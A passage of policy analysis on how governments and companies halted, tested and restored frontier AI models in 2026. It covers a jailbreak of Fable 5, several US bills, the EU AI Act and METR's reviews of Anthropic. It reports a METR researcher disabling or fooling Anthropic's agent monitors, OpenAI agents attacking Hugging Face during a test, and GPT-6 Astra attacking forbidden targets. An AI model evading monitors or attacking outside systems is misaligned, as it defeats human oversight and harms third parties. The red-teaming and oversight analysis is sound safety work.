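If Amazon had found the jailbreak in September instead, the AI Office could have asked Anthropic for its test results, then had experts try the technique on Fable 5 and on weaker models. The comparison would matter legally because the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, Anthropic would have a strong argument that the jailbreak poses no systemic risk.

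Anthropic would normally have had at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposed a measure. The Commission would have had to claim urgency to shut the model down the same evening, and hear the company afterwards. Anthropic could have challenged the measure in the EU's General Court, but it would have stayed in force unless the court suspended it. A withdrawal would have applied only to the EU market, so American customers would have kept access.

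A binding commitment seems the more likely outcome. Anthropic's promises to investigate jailbreaks quickly and share new safeguards for testing would fit Article 93 because they reduce a risk, but its promise to supply computing power for government research probably would not.

Article 93 has no rule on restoring access. It doesn't limit how long a withdrawal lasts, set a test for the repaired model or give the Commission a deadline for answering a company that believes it has fixed the problem. Anthropic would have had to persuade the AI Office, much as it had to persuade the Commerce Department.

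### The FRONTIER Act

A House bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), gives the most detailed American answer to these questions. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July with Lori Trahan and four other members from both parties (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, but the details below come from the July text.

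The bill lets the Commerce Secretary halt a model only after finding that developing, releasing or internally using it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon, acted without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or serious crime, or escaped control.

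Amazon's finding probably would not have met that definition, since a few minor bugs rarely cause a billion dollars of damage. Anthropic could also have relied on its comparison test, because help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". But officials could cite a separate clause, which excludes information that people can already get "from a source other than a foundation model". They could argue that information from GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 is not excluded, because both are foundation models. Anthropic would have had a stronger case if it had shown that the flaws were already in public vulnerability databases.

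Lutnick could still have acted that Friday, because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination, with no technical assessment. He would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the problem and be heard, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent for that. The bill sets no minimum notice period, so he might have argued that 90 minutes was enough.

The order would have been much more informative than the June letter. It would have had to describe the source of the danger and any possible repair, and list the criteria for lifting the order. Lutnick could also have limited it to certain users or to versions without a particular safeguard. For example, he could have barred Fable 5 only until it had a classifier for Amazon's technique.

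Applied to an order served on 12 June, the bill's deadlines produce this timetable:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Congress receives a copy of the order | 15 June |
| Anthropic applies for a hearing | 22 June |
| Commerce decides the case, if Anthropic applied on the last day | 22 July |
| The provisional order lapses | 27 July |
| A final order issued on 22 July lapses, unless renewed | 20 October |

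At the hearing, Commerce would have had to hand over all the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supported the order. This would have been an improvement on June's verbal evidence. However, the Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the department would have been judging its own order.

Anthropic could also have applied to have the order lifted as soon as its classifier was ready, and Commerce would have had 14 days to answer in writing. The Secretary must lift an order once the model meets the stated criteria or no longer presents an imminent catastrophic risk, so the company doesn't have to prove that its model is safe in every respect. The bill doesn't specify who bears the burden of proof at this stage or require anyone to test the repaired model before it returns.

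If Commerce had lifted the order on 30 June, it would have had to publish its reasons, with sensitive details removed. Outsiders would then have had an official explanation as well as Anthropic's one-sentence summary of CAISI's verdict.

The weakest part is access to the courts. Except for constitutional claims, no court can review a provisional order until the Secretary issues a final one, and if the provisional order lapses or the Secretary lifts it first, that review never becomes available. The real episode lasted 18 days, so under these rules it could have begun and ended without any judge examining the evidence. A company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the challenge unless the court decides otherwise.

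The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit applies only to actions taken on that ground, so it may not rule out another export-control letter like the one in June, which cited emerging technologies and foreign military intelligence. An official who couldn't prove such a risk would have a strong incentive to use export law instead.

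### Who would do the testing

The FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations, private bodies licensed by the Commerce Department. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire one. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the company's safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

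If the verifier had concluded that Amazon's jailbreak undermined an earlier favourable report, it would have had seven days to file a new one. If it had found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have had to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The department could also have ordered an extra assessment to check Anthropic's repair. This would have given officials evidence from a source other than Amazon and Anthropic.

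Trahan released a summary of her revised bill on 19 November, Targeted News Service reported. The July version would have blocked new state rules on disclosure, auditing and incident reporting for frontier AI. Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favoured the July version, traces the issue to an earlier draft of nearly 300 pages, which drew heavy criticism for overriding state law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws. The bill still relies on independent verifiers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

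Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would create a full licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

Under MONITOR, the main decision about Fable 5 would have come before 9 June, on evidence from an independent verifier. Anthropic had strong evidence for that stage because testers had found no universal jailbreak. Amazon's discovery would then have raised the question of whether to withdraw approval. Hashim and colleagues cover approval before release, but not how a halted model could return or how its developer could appeal. If Anthropic had to apply again from scratch, a small repair could have led to a full review.

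The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline on 19 November and then a discussion draft. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, such as an attack like the one on Hugging Face.

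This arrangement would have helped most on the Thursday and Friday before the June order. Evaluators already working inside Anthropic could have tried Amazon's technique the same day, and run it on weaker models, before anyone in Washington had to choose between the two companies' accounts. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "due process" and an emergency power for cases of "serious and immediate danger", but does not describe an appeal or the conditions for lifting a halt.

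Lawmakers also disagree about which department should have the power. A bipartisan bill from Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported. An earlier Senate bill would have kept advanced systems off the market until they met safety criteria in an Energy Department programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Energy has laboratories with weapons expertise, and Homeland Security includes the agency that helps defend civilian networks. Commerce has CAISI and had already handled the June case, which may explain why the newer bills would give it the power.

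### Anthropic's draft bill and Amodei's plan

On 16 October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress as its own proposal. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

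This proposal would have changed the June episode more than any other. Lutnick could not have stopped Fable 5 with a letter. Government lawyers would have had to bring their evidence to a judge, and Anthropic would have answered with its comparison test. On the public evidence, the government would probably have lost and the model would have stayed online, so Anthropic would hardly have needed an appeal or a procedure for restoring access.

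In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably made it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. The second point depends partly on how much power the government has now, and the case for using export law against a chatbot was weak. But the draft's standard is hard to meet even with good evidence, because officials might know that a model could help attackers and still be unable to prove that a catastrophe was imminent.

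Federal judges can issue temporary orders within hours, so requiring a court's permission does not have to make an emergency response slow. The harder problem is that a judge would need an independent expert to explain whether a jailbreak had exposed a serious capability, and might not give much weight to the draft's unlicensed evaluators.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a tougher system the next month. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposed a general pause but wanted a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

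These are mainly controls on how companies develop models. They would have produced more evidence about Fable 5 before its launch, and resident evaluators could have checked Amazon's report quickly. But a waiting period for AI-assisted research does not help officials decide how to respond to a jailbreak that someone finds three days after a model goes on sale.

### The bills' prospects

None of these proposals was close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026)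 reported little consensus and a president who remained opposed to regulation.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. Sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, which Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, which gives it a small advantage because Trump could veto a bill that passed mainly with Democratic votes.

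The White House is acting without a statute. Its Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If they comply, private auditors could be reviewing AI companies before Congress has decided who should license those auditors.

### Objections to a halting power

Critics worry that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Strict rules can protect big companies if smaller ones can't afford to follow them. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by requiring independent verifiers only for very large developers, although its emergency power also covers smaller companies that train a large enough model. The bill lets officials raise the size thresholds but not lower them, so it might not cover a small company that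 learns to build a dangerous model cheaply.

Capture could also happen through the choice of tests. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups, including FAR.AI and Consumer Reports, asked the Senate to let the government, not the companies, set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what they asked for. Under the FRONTIER Act, companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, who might fear losing a client after a harsh report.

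The July bill has some protection against this. Verifiers must prove their independence from the AI industry, and Commerce can revoke their licences if models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up with the technology better than fixed rules. He said the verifiers should be accountable for real-world outcomes. But the bill protects them from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except where their wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury, so accountability would depend mainly on the threat of losing a licence.

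Government evaluators aren't paid by the companies they test, but there may be too few of them. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) raises this concern about OpenAI's proposal to make testing by CAISI a condition of release. Such a requirement is effective only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The institute still thought government assessments could be faster and more independent than those of a private industry built from scratch, because there are only about five frontier laboratories to cover. That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's approach, provided Congress gives CAISI a much larger budget.

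Delay is a more serious weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary would get the emergency power almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Until then, the Secretary could halt models without the standards and resident evaluators meant to inform that decision, which is close to the position in June. That is a long wait when OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Astra in under five months. Congress could shorten the gap by applying these measures first to the few companies whose models CAISI already tests.

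A halt also takes a useful tool away from defenders, while attackers can still use other models. The July version of the FRONTIER Act requires verifiers to weigh a model's benefits against its risks, but does not require the Secretary to do so before issuing an emergency order. The Secretary could exempt some groups of users from the order. With such an exemption, hospitals and power companies could have kept access to Mythos 5 instead of regaining it two weeks later.

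## How the cases compare with voluntary commitments, and who answers for the decisions

Until Congress passes one of these bills, American AI companies will decide who can use their models mostly under their own voluntary commitments. Each company judges its own evidence under this arrangement, so the commitments are a useful baseline for assessing what government testing added in 2026.

### What companies have promised

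*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes an early set of these promises. In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies agreed to red-team their models, share information about risks with governments and each other, protect model weights, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

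None of the eight voluntary commitments requires a company to withdraw a model. At first they applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company could avoid them by launching a model slightly weaker than the best one available. In September 2023 the White House changed the threshold so that they applied to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced model.

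Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories must set thresholds at which a risk becomes intolerable, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep risks below them. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments set no test for lifting a halt.

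Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, before the summit. In May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections. The company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) called version 3.0 a "voluntary framework" and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

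Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own plans, and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. It also has rules for regular reports in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models, and for outside reviews of those reports.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, welcomed the risk reports but noted that they still rely largely on self-reporting. GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it would not keep. It also feared that competitors would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies. The new approach is harder for outsiders to enforce, because they now have to judge whether a long technical argument is sound as well as whether Anthropic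 has broken a fairly simple promise.

The newest set of promises is the Paris Call, which France's president, Emmanuel Macron, presented on 9 November 2026. The first list of signatories, in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), had six countries and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine of each. Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone had joined, and the Japanese company Sakana AI was no longer on the list. The later text also added "verification" to the areas where the signatories wanted immediate results.

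Under the Paris Call, developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks. They also promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but that clause uses the word "appropriate" twice, so a company can decide that a particular test is unnecessary. The signatories agree to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They also commit to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this has little effect on American companies until an American authority publishes some.

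The promise most relevant to a halt is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down any model they control, including during training and internal use. Anthropic had already shown in June that it could cut off all its customers within five hours. Extending shutdown to internal use is more valuable, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a company test. But the promise doesn't specify when a developer must use the mechanism, or whether a government can tell it to.

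Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thought the declaration was too weak. The declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Bessent took part in the discussions. The government that took Fable 5 offline therefore has not signed the only one of these agreements that promises a shutdown mechanism.

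### How well they kept their promises

Wang and colleagues did the most detailed study of compliance. They split the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken verbatim from the text. One indicator, for example, was whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each of the 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave the company a point for each indicator these showed it had met. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analyses.

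Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six highest-scoring companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that later proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The other five, including Anthropic and OpenAI, must have averaged a little over 50%. This commitment matters a lot for any system of recalls, because neither a company nor a government can withdraw a stolen copy of a model.

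The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Only one of the eight commitments involved public reporting, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some companies also made promises that hardly applied to them, since they mostly don't develop models and have few weights to protect. A low score therefore means that outsiders couldn't tell whether a company kept its word, but doesn't prove that the company broke it. Wang and colleagues blame this partly on the White House, which set up no way to monitor the commitments. They recommended that companies report what they have done, for example six months after making a promise.

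Evidence on the Seoul commitments is similar. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published the safety framework they had promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, drawing on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores were low. The researchers thought this might be natural in a young field, but many commitments were too vague for anyone to predict a company's decisions from them or check afterwards whether it had kept them. That is a serious problem because, as the researchers note, new laws increasingly build these frameworks into companies' reporting duties.

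The most recent grades come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that seven experts graded nine companies for the institute's Summer 2026 AI Safety Index. Anthropic came first overall and led in five of six areas, but the experts criticised its military work. The index also found that companies were reversing earlier bans on military use and other red lines. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the industry as a whole was failing to address "existential" threats. *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), from the public radio programme Here & Now, described a review published that week as showing that leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols.

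The index grades overall safety practices, so its results aren't comparable with the 53% from 2025. Still, all these studies found that companies differ widely and that outsiders struggle to check their promises. The reported reversals matter especially for restoring access, because a company that can rewrite its policy can also change the conditions for bringing a model back.

### METR's check on Anthropic's risk report

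Letting an outsider see the private evidence can make self-assessment more credible. Anthropic tried this with METR, a non-profit evaluator, in autumn 2026.

In August, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report covering February to July. One section examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, which matters because safeguards and tests may not keep up if models improve much faster. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for this speedup, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company crosses it when it observes or expects overall progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

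Anthropic's public report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

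METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and thought "roughly two" would have described the acceleration more informatively than "less than two". The numerical difference is small, but it matters because Anthropic's policy depends on whether the acceleration is above or below two. Anthropic left out its doubts about this and so understated the acceleration to the public.

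METR published a broader assessment the same day. From 12 August to 29 October, Anthropic had given METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training measurements and interviews with researchers. METR did not ask to try the models itself. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

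This estimate is quite uncertain. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The team said a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI, but that share is also very uncertain.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept control of its conclusions and listed the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. It admitted, in a passage Brinsa quotes, that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic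 co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

In a securities filing that same week, Anthropic had said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, argued on 6 November that Anthropic had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's work may have contributed to the change, although Anthropic already seemed close to this view in its earlier filing.

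An earlier review had also changed what Anthropic told the public. In May, METR (2026) found that the February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. METR then updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed.

The terms of such reviews vary widely. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers another section of the August report, on models that act against their developers' intentions, and is based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions, and the METR reviewers changed only minor points in response to its comments. But Anthropic could have vetoed publication, and readers learn of a review on these terms only if the company allows it to be published.

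METR is also not fully independent of the companies it assesses. METR says on its website that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given it access to models and free use of them for its research. A government tester with its own budget and a legal right to evidence would be in a stronger position, but CAISI has no such right and now relies partly on Anthropic for computing power. METR's advantage over CAISI is that it can publish its disagreement.

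### The arrangements side by side

The table compares how decisions worked in each case. An entry about appeals refers to a procedure that outsiders know about.

| | Who can trigger a halt | Who tests | What standard applies | What is published | What follows from failure | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments | The company | The company, plus outsiders it chooses | The company's own policy | Policies, test summaries and some risk reports | Criticism; the promises carry no penalty | Nobody |
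| CAISI agreements | The company | CAISI, often with UK AISI, alongside the company | No public pass mark | Mostly the companies' accounts | Repairs, if the company agrees | No public procedure |
| Fable 5 | Commerce, by export-control letter | Amazon found the jailbreak; Anthropic and CAISI tested the repair | No published standard | Anthropic's account, including a one-sentence verdict from CAISI | Offline for 18 days, with penalties for disobeying | No public procedure; a customer sued, then dropped the case |
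| Mythos 5 | Commerce, which can also change the list of users | No separate test before its return is public | Officials' approval of each organisation | Press reports of the letter's terms | Loss of access for an organisation or for everyone | No public procedure for excluded organisations |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | OpenAI, CAISI, UK AISI and private groups | OpenAI's framework and unpublished government views | OpenAI's system card | A longer preview, or possibly an order | Nobody; there was no formal order |
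| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | OpenAI, UK AISI and private groups; the US review is undisclosed | OpenAI's framework | OpenAI's system card and UK AISI's later test | OpenAI pauses work or limits access | Nobody outside OpenAI |

The first column shows who acted or could act under each arrangement. Commerce could presumably have sent OpenAI a letter too, and a company can always withdraw its own model.

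Private groups appear in two rows because OpenAI invited several of them. For example, METR (2026) lists a pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the limited preview of that model as a way to give the government time to assess its capabilities. That is a reasonable purpose for a delay, but it doesn't show what result would have extended it.

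None of the cases compared here has a published pass mark set by anyone other than the company. None gives customers or excluded organisations a clear way to appeal, although a government order gave one customer something to challenge in court. The EU AI Act, by contrast, provides for fines and court challenges.

### What companies and governments owe each other

A decision-maker is accountable if it has to explain its decision to someone who can check the explanation and act if it is bad. Neither companies nor the US government met this standard in 2026.

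A developer has a duty to give the government accurate evidence and to warn it early when a serious safeguard fails. Anthropic's four commitments partly cover this. The government also needs to know about dangers that arise before a release. A company can't report a problem it hasn't noticed, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face, so it also has a duty to monitor its own systems well.

The public needs a fair description of the risks, including those the company is unsure about. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. It told the public less than it knew about the acceleration of its research, but Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thought its August report disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to. He also noted that hacking is not one of the August report's core threat models. Readers who wanted to know whether the government had been right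 about Fable 5 would therefore have had to look elsewhere.

Investors get stronger legal protection than users. Companies can face lawsuits for misleading statements in a securities filing, while a misleading statement in a voluntary risk report usually has weaker legal consequences. The risk of such lawsuits gives some legal weight to Anthropic's statement in November that it had crossed its threshold.

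The government owes a company a reason for an order, the evidence behind it and a description of what would end it. In June Anthropic had verbal evidence and no published criteria. Some secrecy is justified if the evidence would help attackers, but officials can still show it to the company's cleared staff. Anthropic later wrote that government involvement in releases needed a "durable, transparent process" and that the same rules should apply to all frontier developers. Such rules would benefit both Anthropic and its competitors, which had no way of knowing whether they would receive similar orders.

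Users lost a tool overnight, though they had done nothing wrong. In a real emergency, the government can't always warn them first, but it could still tell them afterwards why the danger justified the interruption and roughly how long it might last.

Allied countries had even less influence. Just Security points out that a week before the June order, a presidential memorandum had instructed the national security agencies to make sure no company could disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The order then made Anthropic disable a system that allied governments depended on. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country relying on others' technology could be "unplugged overnight".

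The US government's first duty is to its own citizens, and it had some reason to worry that a hostile intelligence service could get access through an ally. But an exemption for allied testers such as UK AISI would have had few drawbacks and produced better evidence. It would also have served the administration's stated aim of leading in AI, which depends on other countries trusting American products.

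### Who would answer for a missed danger?

Suppose criminals had found a new jailbreak for Fable 5 in October 2026 and used it to shut down a hospital network in Ohio. The criminals would be most responsible, but patients and the hospitals would also want to know why the model had been available.

Anthropic would be the easiest to sue because it built the model, sold access to it and controlled its safeguards. It would probably point to CAISI's favourable verdict and to Lutnick's statement that the government had helped to approve the model. American courts usually treat compliance with official rules as evidence of care, not as a complete defence. In this case there was no published rule to comply with, so the argument might be weaker than it sounds. The hospital would also have to show that Fable 5 had contributed something the criminals could not have got elsewhere.

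Suing the US government would be much harder. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits over officials' negligence, but it excludes discretionary decisions, and lifting an export control probably counts as one. It also excludes claims that arise in foreign countries, so a hospital in Lyon would be even less likely to succeed. CAISI could say that it only tests models and never had the power to approve one. Lutnick and the president would answer to Congress and voters if the public learned enough to blame them.

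Who deserves the blame would depend on why the tests missed the danger. If the attack was a simple variation on Amazon's technique, Anthropic had repaired the safeguard too narrowly and CAISI had failed to notice. If it used an entirely different method, a careful tester might still have missed it, and Anthropic had warned that nobody could make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. But without a record of what CAISI tried, a court or a congressional committee would have trouble telling these cases apart.

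A safeguard can also fail after passing a test. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had overlooked for eleven months. The gap led the company to revise its assessment of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. If a similar lapse occurred after access to a model was restored, the company would be mainly at fault, because government testers see only the version they are given, for a limited time.

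Mythos 5 would produce a different dispute. If an employee of an approved organisation used the model for an attack, Anthropic could say that officials had approved the organisation. Officials could reply that the company was responsible for monitoring its users, and both could blame the employer for not vetting its staff. With GPT-5.6 Sol, even who chose the first customers would be in dispute, since OpenAI's public description of the government's role differs from what Altman reportedly told his staff.

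OpenAI disclosed its involvement in the attack on Hugging Face and later published a long account of its mistakes. METR also published a brief independent investigation of how the agents had behaved. OpenAI had run the test alone, so there was little doubt about who should explain it. There has been no comparable public account of the federal review of GPT-5.6, which was under way at the time.

The bills in Congress would settle only part of this. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act covers attacks that nobody intended, but the hospital case involves criminals who misuse a model on purpose, and responsibility for that is harder to assign to the developer. The Paris Call recognises that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders, but leaves each government to write them.

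### Does joint testing add accountability or spread blame?

Supporters of joint testing argue that it makes companies more accountable because someone outside the company checks the evidence. Testing in 2025 supports this argument, since OpenAI and Anthropic both admitted that government testers had found serious flaws in their products and made repairs in response.

GPT-6 Astra is better evidence because the outside testers publicly contradicted the company. OpenAI's system card included UK AISI's finding that Astra sometimes attacked forbidden targets, alongside OpenAI's own more reassuring result. UK AISI then published its December test itself. Critics of the release had numbers to cite, and OpenAI could not claim that UK AISI had found no problems.

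Private evaluators can also give outsiders specific findings, which are much more useful than a general statement that a company's monitoring is strong. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that watches its AI agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of an AI model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. METR added that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, so current models would find it very hard to do the same.

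Critics can reply that joint testing spreads blame, since the company and the government can each point to the other and the public sees neither side's evidence. The Fable 5 case best supports this view. The head of BIS referred Congress to CAISI for the analysis behind the order, but CAISI was under instructions not to publish its reviews. When the model returned, Anthropic cited CAISI's verdict and Lutnick cited the government's work with Anthropic. By then both sides wanted the public to believe the safeguards were strong, and neither had much reason to publish any remaining doubts.

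American officials' reviews of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra also divided responsibility. Altman could describe the reviews as collaborative or productive, and the government did not have to explain what it had checked. Mythos 5 is weaker evidence about testing because its return depended mainly on a list of approved users, but that list divided responsibility among even more parties.

Without joint testing, it is usually clear who is to blame if something goes wrong. OpenAI alone decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and it would have been answerable for any harm if it had released the model. But outsiders must depend on the company to find and admit its own mistakes, and studies of voluntary commitments show how little outsiders can check. METR's comparison of Anthropic's public and private reports shows that even a fairly open company can leave out an inconvenient doubt.

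The cases therefore support both claims, and which one a case supports depends mostly on whether the evaluator published its findings. UK AISI and METR published specific findings, including unwelcome ones, which made the companies more accountable. CAISI's secret review of Fable 5 may have been just as careful, but it gave Anthropic and the Commerce Department a shared verdict that outsiders could not examine.

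CAISI could fix much of this without revealing any secrets. METR's reports begin with a short statement of whether the company redacted anything and whether the conclusions depend on it. For Fable 5, CAISI could have added a few lines on how much time and access it had, what methods it used, and what it would have counted as a failure. A named official could then have explained why the results were enough to lift the controls. If the model later caused harm, a court or Congress would at least know who had checked what.

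Companies might share less with a government tester that publishes such statements, particularly while the agreements are voluntary. But UK AISI's experience suggests the risk is modest. The institute published unflattering results about GPT-6 Astra in September, and by December it was testing GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards switched off.
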